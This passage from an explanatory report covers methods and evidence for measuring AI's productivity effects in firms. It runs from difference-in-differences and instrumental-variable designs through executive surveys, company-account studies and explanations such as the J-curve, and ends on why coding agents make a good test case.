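The key assumption is parallel trends, meaning that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the agent. That amount can be measured as a number of pull requests or as a percentage. The agent added 42 pull requests if both groups would otherwise have grown by 18, but 24 if both would have grown by 9 percent. A percentage is usually more sensible when the groups differ in size, but the firm should choose between the two measures before it sees the results.

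A firm can check whether the groups followed similar trends before the rollout. Similar trends support the assumption but don't prove it, because the assumption is about what happens after the rollout. It fails if managers give the agent first to teams that are about to become busier, such as one preparing a product launch.

In a staggered rollout, groups start at different times, and those still waiting serve as the comparison. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses this design on 718 firms. Comparing a new group with one that already has the tool can hide the effect, because the earlier group's gains may still be growing. Suppose team A starts in January and gains 5 percent in the first quarter, rising to 10 percent in the second as it learns. Team B starts in April and gains 5 percent in the second quarter. Both teams improve by 5 percentage points between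 the two quarters because of the agent, so comparing B with A shows no effect. Comparing B with a team that has not started yet avoids this problem.

An event outside the firm can also provide a comparison. On 12 June 2026, a US export control directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5, which was restored on 1 July. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared 297 developers who had used Fable 5 with 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. Because the Fable 5 users lost access and then regained it, an unrelated event could produce the same pattern only if it began and ended at the same times.

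With access to Fable 5, the share of pull requests merged within seven days was 1.4 percentage points higher, with an interval from −1.4 to +4.3. Hua also ran a placebo test, which looks for an effect where there should be none. Fable 5 was unavailable in the weeks before its release and during its suspension, so the gap between the groups should have been the same in both periods. The estimated difference was −2.6 points, with an interval from −6.2 to +1.1. The interval includes zero, but the placebo estimate is larger in magnitude than the estimated effect, so the study could not have detected an effect that small.

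The outcome also had little room to improve, because the Fable 5 group was already getting 92.7 percent of its pull requests merged within a week before the release. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, authors merged 95 percent themselves, so a merge usually did not mean that anyone else had accepted the work. Hua's result therefore does not contradict METR's pilot, which measured how good the finished work was and compared Fable 5 with an older model.

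### Synthetic control

When only one division gets the tool and no other division closely resembles it, synthetic control compares it with a weighted average of several others. The weights are chosen so that this average matches the division's output before the rollout.

Suppose a bank gives an agent to its payments division, which merges 84 pull requests a month. The mortgage division merges 100 and the savings division 60. A mix of 60 percent mortgages and 40 percent savings matches payments:

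$$0.6 \times 100 + 0.4 \times 60 = 84$$

After the rollout, the mortgage division merges 105 pull requests a month and the savings division merges 70, so the mix is 0.6 × 105 + 0.4 × 70 = 91. If the payments division merges 98, the estimated gain is 7 pull requests a month, or 7.7 percent.

The method assumes that a mix that tracked the division before the rollout would have kept tracking it without AI. Matching a single month is not evidence for this assumption, because some pair of weights will nearly always produce a match. The mix needs to follow the division through a long period of busy and quiet months. The method also fails when the division is an outlier, because no mix of smaller divisions can match one that produces more than any of them.

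To judge whether the 7.7 percent gain could be due to chance, the bank can repeat the calculation for each division that did not get the agent. If several of them show "gains" of 8 percent, the result for payments is weak evidence that the agent helped. This test is almost useless with only two other divisions, so synthetic control suits large firms and studies of many firms.

### Comparing a person's own weeks

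A firm can also compare each developer's weeks with AI against the same developer's weeks without it. This removes the effect of differences in skill between developers, as long as those differences stay constant. The method assumes that nothing else that affects output differs between the two kinds of week. That is often false, because developers use an agent when they have a lot of code to write and don't use it in weeks full of meetings.

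Hua used this approach for upgrades from one Claude model to the next. Among 1,208 developers who switched at one of five upgrades, the share of pull requests merged within seven days changed by −0.9 percentage points, with an interval from −1.9 to +0.2. The developers had chosen to switch, and the share of their pull requests that were in their own repositories, where merging is easier, rose from 64.3 to 74.5 percent.

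Comparing developers only with their own earlier weeks can be misleading, as it would have been for merged pull requests. Developers opened fewer pull requests in the week after a release than in the week before, whether or not they had switched to the new model. For those who switched, that comparison would have made the new model look responsible for the decline. Compared with developers who did not switch, they merged 2.4 percent more pull requests, with an interval from −4.9 to +10.2 percent.

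A firm can improve on this by randomly choosing the weeks in which each developer may use the agent. But a developer who knows the agent will be back on Monday may put off tasks the agent does well, which makes the weeks without it look worse than they otherwise would.

### Instrumental variables

The last design needs what economists call an instrument, which is something that changes how much people use AI but doesn't affect their output in any other way. A firm can create one by using a lottery to assign places on a short training course.

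Suppose 70 percent of the invited developers then use the agent, against 20 percent of the others, and the invited group's output is 5 percent higher. The invitation changed the behaviour of only half the group, so the effect on those people must be twice as large:

$$\frac{5\%}{0.70 - 0.20} = 10\%$$

The estimate applies only to developers who use the agent because they were invited, not to those who would have used it anyway or those who refuse even when invited.

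The same reasoning applies to the suspension of Fable 5. Developers in Hua's group used the model for 82.3 percent of their pull requests before the suspension, 0.9 percent during it, and 26.9 percent after it. The average for the two periods with access was 54.6 percent, 53.7 points higher than during the suspension. Dividing the 1.4-point effect of access by that difference gives about 2.6 points per pull request made with Fable 5, close to Hua's estimate of 2.7.

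The method fails if the instrument affects output directly. A course that also teaches developers to write better tests would raise output even if nobody used the agent, and the estimate would wrongly include that gain as an effect of the agent. The method is also unreliable when the instrument is weak. If the invitation raises use by only 5 percentage points, the formula multiplies the invitation's estimated effect on output, and any error in it, by 20.

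### What a firm can run itself

| Design | Key assumption | Typical failure | Can a firm run it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomise tasks | People submit their usual tasks and finish them | They withhold tasks they don't want to do by hand | Yes, if staff will do some work without AI |
| Randomise people or teams | One group's tools do not affect the other's output | Too few people, or extra reviewing for the other group | Yes, with several hundred developers |
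| Staggered difference-in-differences | The groups would have changed equally | The busiest teams go first | Yes, if the rollout takes months |
| Synthetic control | The mix would have kept tracking the division | Short records or an unusual division | Only with many comparable divisions |
| A person's own weeks | Only the use of AI differs between weeks | People use AI when the work suits it | Yes, but the evidence is weak without a comparison group |
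| Instrumental variable | The instrument works only through AI use | It hardly changes use, or it affects output directly | Yes, with a lottery for training or licences |

For most firms the best choice is a staggered rollout in random order. Every team gets the agent eventually, which makes the random order easier to accept, and managers cannot put the busiest teams first. The firm can pair teams of similar size and type of work, then toss a coin to decide which of each pair starts now and which waits three months. The drawback is the delay for half the teams. A firm with six teams will not learn much from this and may do better with a trial on individual tasks.

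The analysis should keep every team in its randomly assigned group, even if some teams given the agent don't use it. Moving those teams to the comparison group would bring back selection bias.

None of this works without records from before the rollout. The firm needs:

- A list of everyone who could get the agent, with their role, team and length of service. A list of users alone leaves no comparison group.
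- Each person's weekly figures on the chosen measures. Microsoft's researchers used 13 weeks of earlier records, but a firm with a busy season needs at least a year.
- The AI tools each person already uses, including private accounts if staff will admit to them.
- For a trial on tasks, a description of each task and a forecast of its time with and without AI, both written before the coin flip.
- The planned start date for each team and the reason for any exception. Actual start dates can be added as the rollout proceeds.
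- A log of hires, departures, reorganisations and large new customers, which somebody must keep up until the comparison ends.
- A short plan that names the comparison group and the end date, so that nobody can stop the trial in the week when the numbers look best.

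## What executives and company accounts show across whole firms

A trial inside one firm can show what a coding agent did for that firm's developers, but not whether firms in general earn more because of AI. Economists study that question by asking executives how AI has affected their own firm, or by comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't. Executives know their business well but have to guess how their firm would have done without AI. Comparing firms avoids that guess, but the firms that adopt AI were often already doing better. Nearly all of this evidence concerns AI in general, from chatbots to factory robots, and most of it dates from 2025 or earlier.

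### What executives report

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, put the same questions to senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Central banks run the first three panels, and Macquarie University runs the Australian one. The American and British panels do not pay their members, and recruiters confirm each person's position by telephone. These precautions guard against impostors, who can sign up in large numbers for paid online surveys of executives.

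On average, 69 percent of the firms used some form of AI, from 78 percent in the United States to 59 percent in Australia. Text generation was the most common use, at 41 percent, but the broad definition of AI also included robots and autonomous vehicles.

The executives judged how AI had affected their firm's sales per employee over the previous three years. They could choose no impact, a small rise or fall (under 5 percent) or a large one (over 5 percent). No impact was the answer of 89 percent, and more than 90 percent saw no effect on the number of employees either. To calculate an average, Yotzov and colleagues counted a small change as 2.5 percent and a large one as 7.5 percent, which gave a productivity gain of 0.29 percent over three years. Only 11 percent of firms reported any change, so the average change among those firms was

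$$\frac{0.29\%}{0.11} \approx 2.6\%$$

The 89 percent includes firms that do not use AI. If every reported effect came from a firm that uses AI, then about one in six users (11 out of every 69) saw an effect. Many users had started recently. In Britain, the share of firms using AI rose from 61 to 71 percent between early 2025 and the following winter, so some firms did not use AI for most of the three-year window.

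The answer options probably miss some small gains as well. An executive who suspects that AI raised sales per employee by half a percent might tick "no impact", since sales ordinarily fluctuate by much more than that. If the 89 percent of firms that reported no impact had actually gained 0.5 percent on average, the overall gain would be 0.29 + 0.89 × 0.5 ≈ 0.74 percent, which is still small but two and a half times the published figure.

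The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years and to cut employment by 0.7 percent. American executives expected a productivity gain of 2.3 percent and German ones 0.9 percent. Most of the forecast comes from a minority of firms, because 60 percent expected no effect, 25 percent a small gain and 12 percent a large one:

$$0.25 \times 2.5\% + 0.12 \times 7.5\% \approx 1.5\%$$

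Including the few firms that expected a fall lowers the forecast to about 1.4 percent. The forecast would be about 1.7 percent if a "large" gain meant 10 percent instead of 7.5.

There are reasons to discount executives' estimates of AI's effects. Yotzov and colleagues point out that executives forecast their own sales well, but in one of the panels an extra percentage point of expected sales growth went with only about half a point of actual growth. A firm can also check a sales forecast against its books a year later, but it never learns what its sales would have been without AI. Expected job cuts have already exceeded reported ones. Tinkoff and colleagues report that in the McKinsey survey, the share of respondents who expected in 2025 that AI would shrink their workforce was about double the share who said in 2026 that it had.

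The share of McKinsey's respondents who credited AI with some of their organisation's EBIT also hardly changed from the year before, at 37 percent in 2026, even though the share who said their organisation was scaling AI across the enterprise rose from 38 to 44 percent. AI's contribution to profits could still have grown, because a firm that credited AI with 1 percent of EBIT one year and 3 percent the next would count once in each year.

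About 6 percent of respondents were what McKinsey calls AI high performers, a share that was also unchanged. They attribute at least 5 percent of EBIT to AI and describe its impact as "significant". A firm with revenue of €20 million and EBIT of €2 million meets the first condition with an AI contribution of only €100,000, or 0.5 percent of revenue. High performers more often redesign their workflows around AI, and McKinsey recommends that other firms do the same. But the comparison can't show that the redesign caused the gain, because McKinsey selected this group by its reported success, and executives who have led a costly redesign have a motive to credit AI with the profit.

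### The claim that 95 percent of firms get no return

*The GenAI Divide*, a widely shared 2025 report from the NANDA project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was far more pessimistic, stating that 95 percent of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. It drew on 52 interviews, survey answers from 153 senior leaders and a review of more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects. The interviewees described their own projects, and nobody checked the returns against company accounts.

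The figure concerns AI tools made for a specific task, whether built in-house or bought from a vendor. According to the report, 60 percent of organisations had evaluated such a tool, 20 percent had piloted one, and 5 percent had successfully put one into production. Success meant that users or executives had noticed a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit.

The other 95 percent therefore includes the 40 percent of organisations that never looked at such a tool and the 40 percent that looked but ran no pilot. These organisations did not try a tool, so they did not fail to earn a return on one. Twenty percent of organisations ran a pilot and 5 percent succeeded, so the failure rate among those that ran one was 75 percent. The calculation excludes general chatbots, which the report found in use at about 40 percent of organisations.

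The sample is also small for such a precise claim, since five percent of 52 organisations is two or three. A pilot that started in spring 2025 had little time to affect profit before the report came out that summer, and Deloitte's executives described payback periods of two to four years. The report is reasonable evidence that many pilots of custom tools stalled in early 2025, but it does not measure the share of firms that lose money on AI. McKinsey's 37 percent contradicts the popular reading of the report.

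### Reported gains and implied gains

Baslandze and colleagues asked financial executives about productivity in two ways and got different answers. Of their 748 responses, 603 came from a regular panel that Duke University runs with the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta, and the rest came from other senior finance staff. When the researchers asked directly how much AI had changed output per worker in 2025, the average answer was 1.8 percent.

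The implied gain comes from the same executives' separate answers on revenue and employment:

$$\Delta \ln (Y/L)^{AI}_{i} = \Delta \ln Y^{AI}_{i} - \Delta \ln L^{AI}_{i}$$

Here $Y_i$ is the revenue of firm $i$, $L_i$ is its number of employees, and $\Delta \ln$ is the change in the logarithm, which is close to the percentage change when changes are small. The superscript marks the part of the change that the executive attributes to AI. This measure averaged 0.6 percent in 2025 but was zero or negative in at least three-quarters of firms, so a minority of firms accounts for the whole average, much as in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues.

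Baslandze and colleagues call the lower figure "measured" productivity in their abstract, but both terms on the right-hand side rest on an executive's guess about what would have happened without AI, not on company accounts. The implied gain is too large if the executive credits AI with sales that would have happened anyway, and too small if the executive overlooks customers who stayed because AI improved the service. The 0.6 percent is useful mainly as a consistency check, and it suggests that the 1.8 percent was not an estimate of revenue per worker.

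Part of the gap could come from the answer options, which were again ranges. A change of 1 to 5 percent counts as 3 percent, and "little to no change" counts as zero. If an executive believes AI raised output per worker by 1.2 percent and revenue by 0.9 percent, with the same staff, the reported gain would be 3 percent and the implied gain would be zero. Baslandze and colleagues repeated the calculation with the lower and upper ends of the ranges, and the gap remained.

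Their preferred explanation is that revenue arrives late. In each sector, the gain executives reported for 2025 was about the same as the implied gain they expected for 2026, and both averaged 1.8 percent overall. That fits a one-year delay, but the 2026 figure is a forecast. The executives also raised their direct estimate to 3.0 percent for 2026, so the gap between the two measures was 1.2 percentage points in both years. If revenue were catching up, the gap should have narrowed, unless new gains widened it just as fast.

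The reasons firms gave for investing in AI suggest another explanation. Among firms that invested, those that rated production efficiency as a very important motive reported gains 1.1 points higher in 2025, but their implied gains were no higher. Implied gains were 0.8 points higher among firms that wanted better products, and also among those that wanted to reach or serve customers more effectively. An efficiency gain that lets staff finish early or saves materials does not raise revenue, so the implied measure misses it, even though saving materials lowers a firm's costs.

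### Capital deepening and total factor productivity

Output per worker can rise because each worker has more equipment, which economists call capital deepening. It can also rise because the firm gets more out of the same workers and equipment, which is growth in total factor productivity (TFP). To separate the two, Baslandze and colleagues use the Cobb–Douglas function, in which output depends on capital $K$, labour $L$ and a productivity term $A$:

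$$Y = A K^{\alpha} L^{1-\alpha}$$

The exponent $\alpha$ is capital's share of income. Baslandze and colleagues set it at 0.4 for manufacturing and construction, 0.2 for low-skill services, and 0.3 for high-skill services and finance. Dividing by $L$ and taking changes in logarithms gives

$$\Delta \ln (Y/L) = \underbrace{\alpha \, \Delta \ln (K/L)}_{\text{capital deepening}} + \underbrace{\Delta \ln A}_{\text{TFP}}$$

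Suppose AI raises an insurer's revenue per worker by 2 percent and its capital per worker by 1 percent. Capital deepening then accounts for 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 points of the gain, and TFP for the other 1.7. In the survey, capital deepening accounted for about 15 percent of the implied gain on average. The capital figures were also the executives' own estimates of how much AI had changed the book value of their firm's property, equipment and intangible assets.

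TFP here is a residual, so it includes everything the capital term leaves out. Because $Y$ is revenue, a firm that raises its prices appears to have higher TFP. A firm that buys a €100,000 server to run a model adds to its capital, but if it pays a subscription for the same model, its capital doesn't change and the entire gain counts as TFP. Large firms expected to spend 55 percent of their 2026 AI budget on subscriptions, services and training, and small firms 64 percent. High TFP in this survey therefore doesn't mean the gain was cheap, because the formula doesn't subtract the cost of the subscription.

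### What company accounts show

*AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) matches firms' survey responses with their accounts, so it does not rely on anyone's estimate of what AI had achieved. The responses come from the European Investment Bank (EIB) annual survey of about 12,000 firms in the European Union and 800 in the United States, none of them in finance. The researchers work at the EIB and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks.

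More productive firms are more likely to adopt AI, so Aldasoro and colleagues used the adoption rate of similar American firms as an instrumental variable. They matched each European firm with American firms in the same sector and size class that had similar innovation, investment, management practices and external finance. They assigned those American firms' adoption rate to the European firm as a measure of its exposure to AI.

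An invented example shows how this yields an estimate. One group of European machine makers resembles American firms of which 50 percent use AI, and a second group resembles American firms of which 30 percent do. Suppose the first group turns out to be 10 percentage points more likely to use AI than the second, and 0.4 percent more productive. If exposure to AI is the only reason for the difference in productivity, the effect of adopting AI is

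$$\frac{0.4\%}{0.10} = 4\%$$

The study's actual estimate is also a 4 percent gain in labour productivity from adopting AI. Firms that adopted it paid higher wages, and employment did not fall. Medium and large firms gained most.

The weak point is the assumption that exposure is the only reason. In a column quoted by a reader under Slashdot's *Study of 12,000 EU Firms Finds AI's Productivity Gains Are Real*, the researchers argue that American firms operate under different institutions and policies, so their adoption is plausibly independent of "EU-specific factors". This argument addresses factors such as a European subsidy or a change in German labour law, but not causes that European and American firms share.

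The first group of machine makers resembles heavy adopters in America because of traits like a habit of innovating or good management, which raise productivity with or without AI. The paper controls for country, sector, year and some financial variables. If the traits still add 0.2 percent to the first group's productivity after those controls, the estimate is too high by 0.2 / 0.10 = 2 percentage points, which is half the effect. The paper also reports that the matched firms are nearly identical in observable characteristics. That supports the matching, but it can't show that those characteristics affect productivity only through AI.

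Competition could bias the result in the other direction, because if American firms use AI to win customers from their European counterparts, a high American adoption rate directly lowers the Europeans' sales. The 800 American firms also have to represent 12,000 European ones across many sectors and sizes, so some of the adoption rates must be based on only a few firms. The 4 percent figure therefore deserves less confidence than a result from a randomised trial of the same size, though these problems don't make it wrong.

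The estimate is also weak evidence about coding agents. The EIB asks firms whether they use "big data analytics and AI", a category that includes retailers forecasting demand from past sales. According to heise online's *Economically significant*, the data span five years. Since the paper came out in January 2026, at least two of those years fell before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The authors caution that the result may be a snapshot.

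### Why two studies disagree about capital

The abstract of *AI adoption, productivity and employment* attributes the 4 percent gain to capital deepening because employment did not fall, while Baslandze and colleagues attribute most of their implied gain to TFP. Stable employment rules out staff cuts as the source of higher output per worker, but it does not separate capital deepening from TFP, because either can raise output with the same number of workers. If capital deepening alone produced the whole gain, capital per worker would have to rise by 4 / 0.3 ≈ 13 percent, with $\alpha$ at 0.3.

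Much of the disagreement may come from the kind of AI, because a rise of that size is possible over several years in firms that build data systems but not in a firm that buys chatbot licences. Big data analytics needs servers, databases and purpose-built software, much of which appears on the balance sheet as capital, whereas subscriptions do not. The period also matters, because capital takes longer to build up than the single year Baslandze and colleagues study. They note that in the computer boom of the 1990s, when firms bought their own hardware and software, capital deepening and TFP contributed roughly equal amounts.

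For a firm's return on investment, whether a productivity gain comes from capital deepening or total factor productivity (TFP) matters less than how much the firm spent to get it. Capital deepening requires spending on equipment, and a gain counted as TFP may come with a monthly invoice. The firm has to subtract both costs from its gains.

### Smaller or no differences in the euro area

In July 2026 the European Central Bank published *Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area*, a study of about 6,000 firms in 12 countries by Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues. Around 70 percent of the firms used AI to some degree, but only 7 percent called their use significant. The share of significant users was about the same among small and large firms.

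Ferrando and colleagues compared the productivity of AI users and non-users using what firms reported about changes in their turnover and staff over the past three or six months. They counted a firm as having become more productive if its turnover rose while its staff did not, or if its turnover held steady while its staff shrank. This measure does not depend on anyone's opinion of AI, and it follows the official productivity figures for the euro area fairly closely. On average, they found no significant difference between users and non-users. In information technology, communications and research, however, firms that used AI were more likely to have become more productive.

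The measure is too coarse to rule out a gain of a few percent. It records only the direction of change, so a firm that improves by 1 percent counts the same as one that improves by 20 percent. It also excludes firms whose turnover and staff both grew, because it is unclear from their answers which grew faster. Firms using AI expected to hire more than other firms, so the comparison may exclude some of the firms that did best with AI.

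The positive result in technology sectors is also hard to interpret, because firms that had barely tried AI were about as likely to report higher productivity as firms that used it heavily. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that the first step into AI may matter most. It seems at least as likely that well-run technology firms try AI early and would have improved anyway. Ferrando and colleagues also cite Calvino and Fontanelli (2026), who found that in France only firms that develop AI in-house are significantly more productive. That could mean that deep integration raises productivity, or that productive firms can afford to build their own systems.

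There is less disagreement about employment. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compared industries in Europe and the United States and found no clear evidence that AI adoption is associated with changes in employment.

| Study | How it gets AI's effect | Period | Effect on productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yotzov and colleagues | Executives' estimates | Three years to late 2025 | +0.29%, all firms |
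| Baslandze and colleagues, reported | Executives' direct estimates | 2025 | +1.8%, all firms |
| Baslandze and colleagues, implied | Executives' estimates for revenue and staff | 2025 | +0.6%, all firms |
| Aldasoro and colleagues | Accounts, with matched US firms as instrument | Five years | +4%, adopters only |
| Ferrando and colleagues | Users compared with non-users | Three or six months in 2025 | No significant difference on average |

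The 4 percent gain is less of an outlier than it looks, because it applies only to adopters and may have taken several years to build up. In the EIB data, 45 percent of large firms and 24 percent of small ones had adopted AI. If a third of all firms adopt, a 4 percent gain among them comes to about 1.3 percent across the economy. Baslandze and colleagues put the implied gain among firms that had invested in AI at 0.8 to 1.5 percent in 2025 alone, depending on the sector.

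### Unmeasured investment and the productivity J-curve

Economists have several explanations for why the effect is so small or so late. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson proposed one called the productivity J-curve. They argue that a technology with many uses, such as electricity or computing, raises productivity only after firms have trained their staff and reorganised their work. That effort is an investment, but it consists mostly of employees' time, so it doesn't appear as an asset in the accounts. While it lasts, firms seem to produce less with the same inputs, so measured productivity falls below its true level. Later, the reorganised firms produce more with no recorded investment to explain it, and measured productivity rises above its true level. On a graph, the fall and later rise look like the letter J.

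Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each bring in €100,000 of sales a year. In year 1, five of them stop selling and redesign the firm's processes around AI. In year 2, four people are still on the project, and the early changes have raised everyone else's sales by 2 percent. By year 3, the project is over, and sales per seller are 4 percent above their original level.

| Year | People selling | Sales | Value of redesign work | Total output | Sales per employee |
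|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | €10.0m | €0 | €10.0m | €100,000 |
| 1 | 95 | €9.5m | €0.5m | €10.0m | €95,000 |
| 2 | 96 | €9.8m | €0.4m | €10.2m | €98,000 |
| 3 | 100 | €10.4m | €0 | €10.4m | €104,000 |

Sales per employee fall by 5 percent in year 1 because the firm keeps part of its output instead of selling it, although it produces as much as before. Between years 2 and 3, sales per employee rise by about 6 percent, while total output rises by only 2 percent. An economist who looked only at the first two years would conclude that AI had made the firm less productive. The firm gives up €0.7 million of sales in those two years and gains €0.4 million a year afterwards, so it recovers the lost sales three-quarters of the way through year 4.

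Some evidence supports this account. Slashdot's summary of the BIS and EIB study reports that an extra percentage point of spending on workforce training amplified AI's effect on productivity by 5.9 percent, and an extra point on software and data amplified it by 2.4 percent. Taken literally, the first figure would raise a 4 percent productivity gain to only about 4.2 percent, so the effect of training is in the expected direction but small.

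Brynjolfsson believes the payoff has begun. According to heise online, he credits AI for American productivity growth of 2.7 percent in 2025, twice the average rate of the previous ten years. That acceleration of about 1.35 percentage points can be roughly checked against two estimates from Baslandze and colleagues, both weighted to represent the economy. The implied gain from AI, 0.6 percent, would account for less than half of the acceleration, while the gain executives reported directly, 1.7 percent, would more than account for all of it. The result therefore depends on which estimate is right, and many other things can raise a country's productivity in a single year.

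The J-curve fits the typical firm poorly. It predicts that sales per employee will fall while a firm reorganises, but in all four countries that Yotzov and colleagues surveyed, most executives who noticed any effect reported a rise. The median firm also doesn't seem to have reorganised much, since it spent about $2,000 on AI in 2025, according to the survey by Baslandze and colleagues. That figure excludes staff time, the investment the J-curve is about, but few firms would divert much staff time to make use of $2,000 worth of AI.

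### Too little use

Perhaps most firms simply don't use AI enough for an effect to show. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and American employees reported 1.8 hours. Suppose AI lets people do in those 1.8 hours what would otherwise take 3.6. In a 40-hour week, that saves

$$\frac{3.6 - 1.8}{40} = 4.5\%$$

If the speed-up is 1.5 times instead of 2, the saving is 2.25 percent. Low use therefore explains why firms do not see gains of 20 or 30 percent, but not why they see only 0.29 percent, or seven minutes a week. Either the speed-up is much smaller than users think or most of the saved time does not lead to more sales.

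AI use is growing quickly. Among British executives, average use rose from 0.9 to 1.4 hours a week in less than a year. But the time people spend using AI is becoming a poor measure of how much they use it, at least for developers, because a coding agent can work for hours on a request that took two minutes to write.

Among firms that already use AI, those that use it more do not appear to gain more, which counts against the idea that low use is the main problem. Baslandze and colleagues found that firms that invested in AI had implied gains 1.0 percentage point higher than firms that did not. Among the investors, however, those that spent more did not have significantly larger gains in 2025. In the euro area's technology sectors, heavy users did no better than occasional ones. Neither comparison is an experiment, and spending is a crude measure of use.

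### Gains that stop inside the firm

AI may save a lot of time without the firm earning more. The Korean workers whom Suh and Oh surveyed appeared to keep most of their saved time as slack. McKinsey's survey fits the same pattern, since personal gains were common but effects on EBIT were rarer. So does the finding that firms which invested for efficiency reported larger gains but had no larger increase in revenue per worker.

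All of this evidence is also consistent with people overestimating how much AI helps them, so that the gains were small to begin with. We can't distinguish the two explanations from surveys alone, because surveys include no independent record of the work. Coding agents are a useful test case because a single firm can track a change from the first request to the finished product.

### Gains that are simply small

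AI might also save a good deal on some tasks and still matter little to the whole firm, because those tasks are a small part of its costs. Economists make this argument with Hulten's theorem. In its simplest form, the gain in TFP equals the share of total costs that the affected tasks represent, multiplied by the average saving on them. If AI cuts the cost of writing reports by 25 percent, and reports are 4 percent of a firm's costs, the firm gains

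$$0.04 \times 0.25 = 1\%$$

Yotzov and colleagues cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate, made using this approach, that AI would raise American TFP by at most 0.66 percent over ten years. They contrast it with Briggs and Kodnani's (2023) forecast that generative AI could add 1.5 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth. Much of the difference between such forecasts comes from their assumptions about the share of tasks AI affects and the saving on each task.

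Both inputs go out of date as the technology improves. An estimate based on what chatbots could do in 2023 leaves out work that agents have since taken on. The theorem also applies to small changes in work that firms already do, so it is of little use for estimating gains from products that were too expensive to make before. A low forecast of this kind describes the AI of its time in firms organised much as they are now, and it fits the 2025 surveys quite well.

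### Evidence that would tell the explanations apart

More surveys on whether AI has had an impact will not show which of the four explanations is right, because all four imply the same answer for now. They differ in what they imply about things that few firms record.

The J-curve predicts that firms that put the most staff time into training and redesign will do worst at first and best later. Testing this requires several years of accounts for each firm and a record of the hours spent on that work, valued as an investment. Researchers should compare firms by time since they adopted AI, not by calendar year, because averaging new and old adopters together can hide both the dip and the recovery. If firms that reorganised in 2023 are not already ahead of similar firms that started in 2025, the case for the J-curve is much weaker.

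To test whether firms use AI too little, a company could give randomly chosen departments more training and larger usage limits, and compare them with departments that have ordinary access. If too little use is the problem, the extra use should raise sales or lower costs. Heavier use with no change in output would suggest one of the other two explanations, and the firm would have to measure each step from the task to the customer to tell which. If tasks take 30 percent less time but the firm delivers no more and spends no less, the gain is being lost at a later step inside the firm. The firm could then remove the next bottleneck in some randomly chosen teams and see whether their output rises. If careful timing shows that all tasks together take only 1 percent less time, the gain was too small from the start to have much effect on the firm's results.

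Some of the data will soon be available, because Yotzov and colleagues plan to repeat their surveys twice a year and can already link the British answers to company accounts. The claim that revenue arrives a year late can also be tested directly. If it is right, firms whose executives reported a productivity gain from AI in 2025 should show faster growth in revenue per worker in their 2026 accounts than firms of the same size and sector whose executives reported none. The comparison would need to allow for how fast each firm was growing before it adopted AI.

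## Why coding agents are the leading test case

Coding agents make a good test case mainly because software development leaves a record of the work, which surveys lack. An agent can also check much of its own code, developers are expensive, coding makes up a large part of what businesses do with AI, and developers adopted agents early. Customer support and contract drafting are useful comparisons because at least one of them matches or beats coding on some of these points.

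### A dated record of every change

Developers save their work in commits, each of which records the changed lines, the time, the author's name and usually a short explanation. Researchers can therefore count a team's changes before and after it got an agent, even if nobody planned a study. Many agents also add their own name to a commit or pull request, so anyone can search for their work in public GitHub projects.

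In late November, Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) sampled 1,990 recent public pull requests and found an agent's mark on 17.8 percent of them. The true share is probably higher, because work done in a code editor often carries only the developer's name, and combining several commits into one can delete the mark. But *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) warns that simple searches for these marks may also return false positives. A firm that studies its own staff can avoid many of these errors, because it knows who has a licence and can check the tool's logs.

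Support desks keep a record nearly as good, showing when each complaint arrived, who answered it and when they closed it. Ramp's *2026 Summer Business Spending Report* (2026), which draws on card and bill payments by more than 70,000 US businesses, calls AI support bots a rare category where firms can measure AI's effect directly. Contracts also leave tracked changes, but these are split between the email and files of two firms, and a bad clause may cause no trouble for years.

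One weakness of coding as a test case is that a repository records changes but not their value. Agents make this worse because they encourage nice-to-have tasks that people would otherwise have skipped. Anthropic's *2026 Agentic Coding Trends Report* (2026) puts such tasks at about 27 percent of AI-assisted work, based on internal research at the company, which sells a coding agent. Value is easier to see in customer support, where a customer whose complaint is resolved has received something of value, while a merged pull request may make no difference to any customer. A firm can learn a lot about its return from commits only if it can link them to sales, costs or reported faults.

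### Work that an agent can check

A compiler translates code into a form a computer can run and rejects code that breaks the rules of the language. Together, the compiler and the tests let an agent find and correct many of its own mistakes without help. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, a report on the company's business customers, gives this as one reason software moved to agents first. According to OpenAI, progress in other office work has been slower because many tasks come with little context, are hard to specify and lack clear criteria for a correct result.

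Tests catch only the mistakes somebody thought to test for, and a program can pass them all and still not do what the customer wanted. Anthropic's engineers used AI in roughly 60 percent of their work but said they could fully delegate only 0 to 20 percent of their tasks. They tended to delegate work they could easily verify and keep design decisions for themselves.

A support agent can confirm that a refund went through, but it cannot easily tell whether the customer is satisfied or has given up. A program can check that a contract defines every term it uses, but no test suite can show whether a liability clause protects the firm, because that depends on the other side and perhaps on a court. Anthropic reports that its legal team cut the turnaround for marketing reviews from two or three days to 24 hours by automating tasks such as contract redlining, the marking of proposed changes. The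 faster turnaround does not show whether the lawyers now miss more problems or fewer.

### Expensive staff

Suppose a developer costs a firm $200,000 a year and a support worker $50,000. If AI lets each do 5 percent more useful work, the gain is worth up to $10,000 for the developer and $2,500 for the support worker. Lawyers can cost as much as developers, so pay gives coding no clear advantage over contract drafting as a test case. Higher pay also doesn't make a gain easier to detect, because a 5 percent gain is equally hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in output at any salary.

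Small gains matter only if the tool is cheap. The median business that pays for AI spends $11.95 per employee a month, according to Ramp, and the top 10 percent spend $650. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* puts the figure for the top 1 percent at about $8,000 in July. To cover those bills, a $200,000 developer would need to become more productive by

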